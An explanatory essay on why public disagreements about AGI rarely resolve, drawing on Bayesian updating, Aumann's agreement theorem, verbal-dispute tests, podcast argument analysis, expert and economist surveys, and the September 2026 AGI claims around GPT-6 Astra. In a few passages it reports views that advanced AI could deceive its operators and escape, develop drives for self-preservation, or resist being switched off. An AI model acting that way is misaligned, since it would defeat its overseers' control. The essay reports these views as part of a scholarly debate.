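# Why public disagreements over AGI prospects rarely resolve, and what could help

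## The dispute over AGI and what would count as resolving it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence (AI) that is as capable as people across most intellectual work. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. People disagree about the exact definition. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses a similar definition. Other people reserve the term for machines that are far more capable than humans, or for machines that are conscious.

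AGI used to be a disreputable idea. Ben Goertzel, who worked on it through the 1990s, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people then considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". The idea now guides trillions of dollars of investment, and people who know AI well argue about it constantly in papers, essays and podcasts, but they seldom reach agreement, even after long argument. Two fields can help explain why without a verdict on AGI itself: epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and what good argument requires.

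### Three questions under one name

Public debate about AGI often mixes three questions that require different evidence: whether AGI already exists or present methods can produce it, when it will arrive, and what will happen afterward.

The question of consequences has two parts, whether AGI will transform society at all and whether that transformation will help or harm. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that the first part logically comes before the second, but that the louder dispute over harm tends to draw attention away from the first. In that dispute, the concerned assign a high probability to catastrophe from AI, and the skeptical assign a low one. Answers to the three questions come in almost any combination. A person can believe that AGI arrived in 2023 and changed little, or that it is thirty years away and will be a disaster.

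Views from late 2026 vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, a view Patel came to only that autumn. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) reject "AGI" as a vague label that serves people who use it to raise money. Bender's position had not softened by August 2026, when Bender and Muldowney (2026) put even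 "AI" in quotation marks in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*.

These positions do not line up on a single scale. Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss consequences, and Hanna and Bender deny that there is a well-formed question to answer. Patel and Erdil both give dates, but for different milestones, so the ten years between their dates do not measure how much they disagree. The choice of milestone can matter more than the choice of expert. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to use the machines.

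### Four ways a dispute can end

Beauchamp's chapter *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) distinguishes controversies that are finally resolved from those that stop without reaching resolution or truth. Unless people simply lose interest in it, a dispute over AGI could end in four ways. Only one is resolution in the strict sense, where the parties come to share a view because of reasons they both accept.

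A dispute can resolve without an answer to the question that started it, and on evidence from a discipline that had little to do with the opening arguments. Continental drift is a good example, which Dascal recounts in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*. Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents once formed a single mass and later separated, partly to explain why similar life forms appear on continents now far apart. Scientists fought over the idea for about sixty years, and then almost all of them adopted a substantially modified form of it. The decisive evidence came from paleomagnetism, the study of the magnetic record in rocks, rather than from biology, and Wegener's puzzle about life forms remained unsolved.

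Other disputes dissolve because the parties find that they were using a word differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, because people could set them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, thinks today's machines do not qualify, since a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less data. If Agüera y Arcas means breadth and Bach means efficient learning, both can be right about the same machine. OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived with its Astra model can be examined in the same way, by asking what OpenAI means by AGI. Any disagreement that remains after the terms are clear, such as whether efficient learning matters for what the machine will do next, is real but narrower.

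A dispute can also be settled by a decision, such as a court ruling, a vote or a contract. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI counted a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Two companies can work with a rule like that, but it gives nobody a reason to change their mind about machine intelligence. Someone who thinks profit is irrelevant to the question will still think so after the money comes in. Dascal says that when a quarrel is rooted in attitudes and preferences, an umpire with enough authority can end it for practical purposes, but the conflict of attitudes remains.

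Some disputes become obsolete before anyone resolves them. Around 2024 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models with so much knowledge from so many fields did not connect it to make new discoveries. By the autumn of 2026 AI was producing hundreds of important mathematical results, and it had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. Patel's question no longer applied, though nobody had settled why the earlier models had fallen short. The dispute moved on to whether AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that it can. The wider dispute over AGI could easily go the same way, with each milestone ending one argument and starting another.

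### Why lasting disagreement is puzzling

Some disagreement about AGI is expected, because people read different things and have different experience. It is harder to explain why disagreement lasts among people who share their evidence and talk to each other. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Differences in definition explain some of this disagreement but leave a substantial part unexplained.

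To see what is odd about it, one needs a rule for how evidence should change a belief. Bayes' rule is the standard one. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

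Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, about whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI systems more competent than any human expert. In such an explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. Erdil puts the probability at about 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent, but this example uses 50 percent, or 1 to 1, for simplicity. Suppose they then see a result that both consider three times as likely if the explosion is on its way as if it is not. Erdil's odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent, and Kokotajlo's rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 30 percentage points to 32.

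Much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100, would bring Erdil to 96 percent and Kokotajlo to 99, nearly closing the gap. But that assumes they agree on the ratio, and people in this debate often don't. Patel takes the progress in mathematics as strong evidence about AI research, arguing that both reward persistence on well-scoped problems. Kapoor and colleagues see a large and growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, so the same progress should change their estimates less.

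Bayes' rule therefore leaves room for two people to differ because they started from different priors, have different information or read the evidence differently. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that different information justifies disagreement much less than it seems to. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal, even when they rest on quite different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

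Aumann's own illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the outset. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's toss from the number alone, and with one head and one tail between them, both move to 1/2. If the number of private tosses is also secret, one exchange may not be enough, since 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses. They then have to keep announcing and revising their numbers, and Aumann's result implies that this continues until the numbers match.

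The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people. In every one of them, the first person's estimate is the same number, *p*, whatever private evidence lies behind it. Someone with the same prior who knew only that the truth lay among those situations would average over them and also arrive at *p*. By the same reasoning, this person would arrive at the second person's estimate, *q*. One prior and one set of situations can give only one answer, so *p* equals *q*.

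Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states in which one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can go on differing because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the 1/3 figure.

Lack of time doesn't explain the disagreement either. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Agreement to within ten percentage points would take some multiple of a hundred bits, which is less than a page of text, and participants in the AGI debate have already exchanged more than that.

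### Where public debate departs from the theorem

Aumann's theorem concerns two people's estimates of the same event. People who mean different things by AGI are estimating different events, so the theorem does not apply to them until they agree on what the term means.

Common knowledge is also missing from much of the public argument. In Aumann's account, it arises when people tell each other their posteriors *and trust each other*. Hanna and Bender regard talk of AGI as a cover for other interests. The investor Marc Andreessen, on the opposite side, sorts pessimists about AI into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists, according to Fisher and Severini. Somebody who believes that about an opponent will not treat the opponent's forecast as a summary of what the opponent knows. But distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because Erdil and Kokotajlo told each other their estimates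 in the same conversation, apparently in good faith, and still kept their different numbers, although they found that they agreed on more than Patel had expected. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later results that do not require people to be certain of each other's honesty, or even to be perfect Bayesians. According to these results, if the chance of a misunderstanding is small, the remaining difference of opinion should be small too.

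The remaining assumption is a common prior, which Cowen and Hanson single out as making a big difference. Public debate gives little reason to think it holds. Fisher and Severini trace the split over whether AI will transform society to contrasting views of history and technological change that people hold before they look at any particular system. Kapoor and colleagues say their "worldview and priors about AI progress" shape their research. Economists disagree about whether such differences can be rational. John Harsanyi argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other keep disagreeing.

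A shared prior might not be enough to produce agreement either. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that Aumann's proof relies on further assumptions, such as that the parties commonly know which prior they share and that each updates by Bayes' rule. Lederman constructs six examples in which one such assumption fails and people with a common prior still disagree, even though they commonly know each other's probabilities. Two researchers with the same training could be in that position, sharing a prior without knowing that they do. The examples show that this kind of disagreement is possible, but they don't show that the AGI debate is a case of it.

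Aumann also offered a more ordinary explanation, that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson think this suspicion explains most everyday disagreements. They tentatively suggest that people start out assuming they reason better than others, an assumption they would object to in anyone else. They also describe a simple check. If Mary and John each make full use of what the other tells them, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own last one. Anyone who has followed Erdil and Kokotajlo could make that prediction about them with some confidence.

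## What kinds of disagreement divide the sides

Erdil's 20 percent and Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50 percent are each the conclusion of a chain of reasoning. Two people whose numbers differ disagree at some earlier step, and what might bring them together depends on which step it is. If one of them is relying on an outdated test result, somebody can look up the current one, but no test result will settle a disagreement about how bad human extinction would be. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree over facts, theoretical models or values, and that knowing this matters more than consensus.

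*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the premises of an argument into five kinds: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims (that one thing produces, prevents or changes another), definitions of what a word covers, and judgments that something is good or bad. Guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview program, have used all five in arguing about AI. Each kind calls for a different remedy when people disagree about it.

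| Kind of premise | Example from the podcast | Speaker | What could resolve a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Collecting data |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Updating as evidence accumulates |
| Cause | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages like a spam filter | Yann LeCun | Research and critical tests |
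| Definition | Claims without testable hypotheses are speculation, not science | Marc Andreessen | Translating between the two usages |
| Value | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Negotiation, or recasting the issue in terms the other side values |

Causal claims and forecasts are easy to confuse. "Cheap AI leads firms to replace office staff" is a causal claim, while "AI will do most office work by 2035" is a forecast. Two people can accept the first and still disagree about the second if they expect AI to become cheap at different times.

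### Eight years of podcast arguments

Koçak and colleagues studied which of these kinds of disagreement divides people who argue about AI in public. Their corpus covers 491 of the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Because most interviews last two to three hours, language models did most of the reading. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, each summarized what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked both summaries against the transcript and wrote a final one.

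The same three models then broke each summary down into conclusions, the premises behind them and the links between the premises. They also added premises that the argument needed but the guest had left unstated. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and a typical chain of reasoning contained four to seven premises.

Two doctoral students checked this step by extracting the arguments from thirty summaries by hand, then examining the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. When they repeated the exercise with June 2026 output for the same summaries, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found any fabricated content. This is good evidence that the models can extract a summary's arguments correctly. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the process, because models had written the summaries, and the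 students did not check the later step in which models compared two people's arguments and labeled the differences.

That later step covered three debates, including one about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In that debate, the models labeled 87 conclusions optimistic and 106 pessimistic, labels that roughly match the skeptical and the concerned sides. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without the 40 in which both came from the same person. In 7,526 of these pairs, or 82 percent, the models judged that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

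The models then searched these pairs for clashing premises and separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the two people settled some other disagreement. The models found no clashing premises in 49 pairs. The table gives average shares for the other 7,477.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6 | 40.1 |
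| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Fact | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Value | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Definition | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The two columns differ because people don't disagree evenly about everything they bring up. Facts account for only half as many root disagreements as an even spread would produce, and forecasts account for more than twice as many. Causes and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements.

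These figures look more precise than they are because the many pairs all reuse the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs. Causal roots still exceeded their expected share by 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The small shortfall in definitional roots could be due to chance.

Within a given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, and neither side relied much more than the other on values or on evidence.

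### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun, who won the Turing Award, concludes that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, which gradual development and countermeasures can manage. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is effectively impossible in the long run, and he compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, the two disagree on seven points, three of which underlie the others.

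One root disagreement is over how AI will develop. LeCun expects superintelligence to come gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so engineers can add guardrails at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, rewrite themselves and come into contact with malevolent people. Four other disagreements depend on this one: whether step-by-step guardrails can give lasting safety, whether engineers can reliably build in obedience, whether more capable systems are also more controllable, and whether AI is more like a turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades, or like a perpetual motion machine.

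Another root of the disagreement is causal. LeCun thinks many groups will build AI at the same time, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The last root, which the models classed as factual, comes from the same reply. LeCun says countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy denies that this record applies to a disaster nobody survives.

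Koçak and colleagues point out that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, and describe the remaining disagreement as "three specific, researchable questions". The first seems researchable, since people can watch whether progress is gradual. It is harder to see what research would settle the other two. Nobody can safely test whether humanity would recover from a rogue superintelligence, and the historical record contains only disasters that humanity survived.

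The labels are also debatable. LeCun's claim about history and Yampolskiy's claim about extinction could both be true, so their "factual" disagreement is about whether the history is a good guide to this case. Their conclusions also set different standards, since LeCun says the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of turbojets either, yet people accept the risk of flying. The seven disagreements omit the question of how much safety is enough, which is partly a question of values.

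### What the counts can miss

The corpus is a single podcast whose host chose the guests, and it leans strongly toward science and technology. Legislators or labor organizers might disagree along different lines. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that clarification in a real conversation might resolve some of these disagreements and raise others.

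A more serious problem is that the method captures only the reasons people give. Someone might dislike the idea of intelligent machines, decide that they are dangerous and only then look for causal arguments. The transcript would contain those arguments but not the dislike. Speakers also left value and definitional premises unstated most often, at about 42 and 40 percent, compared with 9 percent for factual premises. The models therefore had to infer much of the material on values and definitions, which seem to matter least in the results.

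Koçak and colleagues answer that inferred premises still count in their analysis, and that an independent project reached the same conclusion after months of structured discussion between opponents. Their comparison with other debates also gives some support. In the debate about AI companions, values made up 30 percent of the roots and definitions 10 percent. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, argued on the podcast that its conversations make people feel less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's argument rested on a preference for real human contact and did not challenge the measurements behind her claim. So the method can detect a conflict of values when there is one, although this debate had too few conclusions to rule out chance as the reason for its larger shares.

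The counts also weight every root equally, so a pair with two causal roots and one value root counts as mostly causal, even if the value root is why the two people still disagree.

Finally, the five kinds include no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI danger, describes a specific way an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models labeled the root of this dispute factual. In a few other cases, the models' labels did not fit the scheme, and Koçak and colleagues classified disputes over whether probability estimates are valid as disputes over values. They suggest treating such disagreements separately in later work.

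### Tools or agents

Koçak and colleagues also cataloged the causal stories on each side. The most common story among pessimists, used by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for humans. Several optimists reply that people design AI, so it lacks the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave to animals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division by asking experts directly.

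Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

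These statements are mostly forecasts and causal claims, which fits the podcast results, but participants' ratings of them were correlated with their preferences. Participants who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that humans can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted anyone to build it gave 1.8. Beliefs about off switches may shape what people want, or the other way around. A causal disagreement on a podcast could stem from conflicting preferences, but neither source can show how often that happens.

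Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The less familiar participants were with it, the more they tended to agree that others overstate catastrophic risk. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the participants who knew it fairly well, 15 percent agreed that humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

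Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing this research and not from rejecting its premises. The correlation fits that explanation, but it also fits others:

- People who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it.
- People who are already worried may become safety researchers and learn the terms at work.
- Experts with an interest in safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, which could distort the relationship in either direction.

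A skeptic could even turn the argument around, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

The survey also included an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant to read either one of three short warnings about powerful technology or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to show that the passages had any effect, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. The result suggests that a brief introduction to the arguments won't close the gap, but it doesn't refute Field's explanation, because five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

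### How fast, or with what effect?

Podcast arguments often mix disagreement about how quickly AI will improve with disagreement about what it will do to the economy. Economists disagree about AI too, and their forecasts make it possible to separate the two. Cunningham had earlier concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) concludes the opposite.

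The survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants then forecast the US economy, both without assuming any scenario and assuming each one in turn.

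A made-up example shows why the second set of forecasts is useful. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2 percent a year if AI progress is slow and 6 percent if it is rapid. One gives rapid progress a probability of 10 percent and the other 50 percent, so their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 4 percent. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give it a probability of 50 percent, but one expects it to bring growth of 3 percent and the other 6 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.5 and 4 percent, nearly the same gap as before, but now they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

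Karger and colleagues measured how much each source contributes to the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, about 84 percent of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

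Economists also disagree about the pace of AI. The middle half gave the rapid scenario a 6.7 to 20 percent chance. But their median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent for slow progress, 2.6 for moderate and 3.3 for rapid, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent adds only around 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. When they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts still ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

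The result therefore depends on the economists' fairly modest view of how much AI can raise growth. Some writers think advanced AI could bring growth of around 30 percent a year. Among people who believed that, the same disagreement about pace would lead to very different growth forecasts, and Cunningham's conclusion might hold for them.

The 16.1 percent may also include some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists could imagine different machines when they read the description of rapid progress, though participants' written explanations suggest that most pictured something similar. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, about which economists disagreed a great deal. Median growth differs by only 0.6 points between them, so separating them would probably narrow the contrast without reversing it. The forecasts for 2050 are harder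 to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so any disagreement about later progress counts as disagreement about effects.

Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which is a weakness of the sample. However, a separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely and still made similar economic forecasts. In their explanations, economists most often mentioned how long businesses take to adopt new technology, citing electricity and personal computers. Sarma and colleagues use the term "economic skeptics" for people who may expect AGI soon but think it will change the economy slowly.

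### What better evidence could settle

Disputes about AI risk seem to be much more about what AI will do than about what words mean or which outcomes are good. Asking the two sides to define their terms or state their values would not resolve most of the podcast disagreements. Evidence is more likely to help, provided it bears on the premise in dispute. If two economists already expect highly capable AI, another record test score should do little to reconcile them, but data on how quickly firms reorganize around AI might help a lot.

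That evidence may take a long time to arrive, because some of the forecasts concern 2050 and some of the causal claims concern machines that nobody has built. Koçak and colleagues worry that in the meantime disagreements about forecasts and causes could turn into conflicts of identity and value, which evidence is less likely to settle.

Disputes about whether AGI has already arrived, like the one between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, may be different, but none of these three studies examined them. The closest comparison is the debate about AI companions, where people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a chatbot offers real connection.

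## Verbal disputes over the meaning of AGI

A dispute is verbal when it arises wholly or partly because the people in it use a word differently. William James gave an example in 1907. A man walks around a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the tree always stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. He does if "go around" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole way. The people arguing know how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to disagree about.

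Arguments over whether AGI has arrived look similar, but some of them may hide a real disagreement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a way to check:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if reasonable people who settled it, either way, would then agree on the original question too.
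3. If there is such a claim, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that claim instead. If there is none, they were disagreeing only about the word.

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to have both sides restate it without the contested word. People arguing about a murder trial can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about who held the knife, but if people arguing about Pluto stop using "planet", it is hard to find anything else in dispute. If the restated claim contains another ambiguous word, the parties can drop that one too. When they are arguing over a definition, they can split the word in two. For example, people who define freedom differently can talk about freedom-1 and freedom-2 and ask whether they disagree about either.

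Chalmers warns that the result depends on who is arguing, since the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. The test also fails for a few words so basic that nothing can replace them, perhaps including "good". "AGI" isn't one of these, since people can describe what a machine does without using the word.

### When the word itself matters

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) notes that calling a dispute "merely verbal" usually implies that it should stop. That is good advice for William James's squirrel dispute, but not for every dispute over a word. Two people can agree on every detail of an interrogation and still argue about whether it was torture, because the label affects how the public will judge it.

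Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word in competing ways, and each promotes their own usage by doing so, often without realizing it. Two people arguing over whether an interrogation was torture may seem to disagree about the interrogation when they actually disagree about what "torture" ought to cover. Explaining what each person means won't end the argument, because each may already understand the other and still want the word used differently.

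Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two dictionary editors could negotiate over the meaning of "AGI" while wanting the same future for AI. People could also agree on the definition and still want opposite futures. To show that a dispute over the word matters, one has to find out what depends on its definition.

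### The September 2026 claims

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this remark as a sign that the term had become marketing.

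Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without the earlier hedges, that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained it. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and saying that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February.

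Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AI had reached AGI, which he defined as the ability to create a $1 billion company. On an earnings call between March and September, he called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His September post did not include the March definition, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

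Critics quickly objected. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test of learning in unfamiliar games Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim by.

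Reports conflict on whether Brockman had a definition of AGI. The Next Web says he relied on OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says neither he nor Huang specified any definition, test or threshold. Brockman's words in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* fit the second account better. He in effect called the definition "this almost blurry thing" and predicted that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This prediction is about both how people will use the word and what the models can do.

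### What is left when the word is gone

If we ban the word "AGI" from the dispute between Brockman and Walsh, Walsh's claim becomes that Astra fails at some things an eight-year-old finds trivial. If they tested Astra together and found such a failure, Walsh would still say that it falls short of human intelligence. Brockman could accept the result and still say that Astra crosses most people's threshold, because he never said it could do everything a child can. Settling Walsh's claim would not settle their argument, so to that extent the argument is verbal.

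Much of the other disagreement disappears in the same way. If Huang uses "AGI" for AI that can create a large company and Walsh uses it for AI that matches every human mental ability, they can both be right. Once people agree on what each model could do and when, they have nothing left to dispute about which was the first AGI. But several disagreements remain after the ban.

**Learning on the job.** Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system adapts to the person it works for, not whether it stores what it learns in its weights (the internal numbers set by training) or in written notes that it consults later. If both sides stopped using the words "learn" and "AGI", they could still ask whether a system with notes improves as much over three months in a job as a new employee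 would, which an employer could investigate. Brockman is impressed by how much models can already do with notes, but someone could agree with him and still expect models that rely on notes to fall short over a longer period.

**Efficiency.** Bach's objection that today's systems need too much data mixes two meanings of efficiency, which Chalmers's subscripts can distinguish. Efficiency-1 is how little data and computing power a system needs to become capable. Efficiency-2 is how quickly the finished system masters something new. Astra does badly on efficiency-1 because its training run was OpenAI's largest ever, but it needed fewer moves than a typical human on most levels of the ARC Prize games. The remaining dispute is whether heavy training leaves weaknesses that show up only in situations unlike any the system has seen.

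**Creativity.** Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. That September OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. This doesn't refute Goertzel's remark about Astra, since a different system found the proof, but it does make "creative" the next word to ban. If creativity means solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, the results Patel describes show that AI has it. If it means finding questions nobody had thought to ask, the evidence is much weaker, and people can disagree about what future models will do.

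**Physical tasks.** Some proposed tests of AGI need a body. The AGI Society lists a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, along with measures of robot autonomy and driving. Nobody in the September argument claimed that Astra could pass the coffee test alone, so whether the test should count is a question about what "AGI" means. How soon software like Astra will be able to run a capable robot is a separate, factual question that matters for forecasting the future of manual work.

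People can also debate AGI's economic effects without using the word. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra growth should add roughly a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected the growth of 10 percent or more that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10 percent, and they are not. Someone who thinks AGI is here therefore has to explain why investors don't expect it to produce such growth. They may have a good explanation, since the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only modest extra growth even from rapid AI progress.

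By Chalmers's test, then, the September dispute was partly verbal, and the public argument concentrated on the verbal part. The substantive questions, about learning, unfamiliar situations and original ideas, would have been just as interesting if OpenAI had never used the term "AGI".

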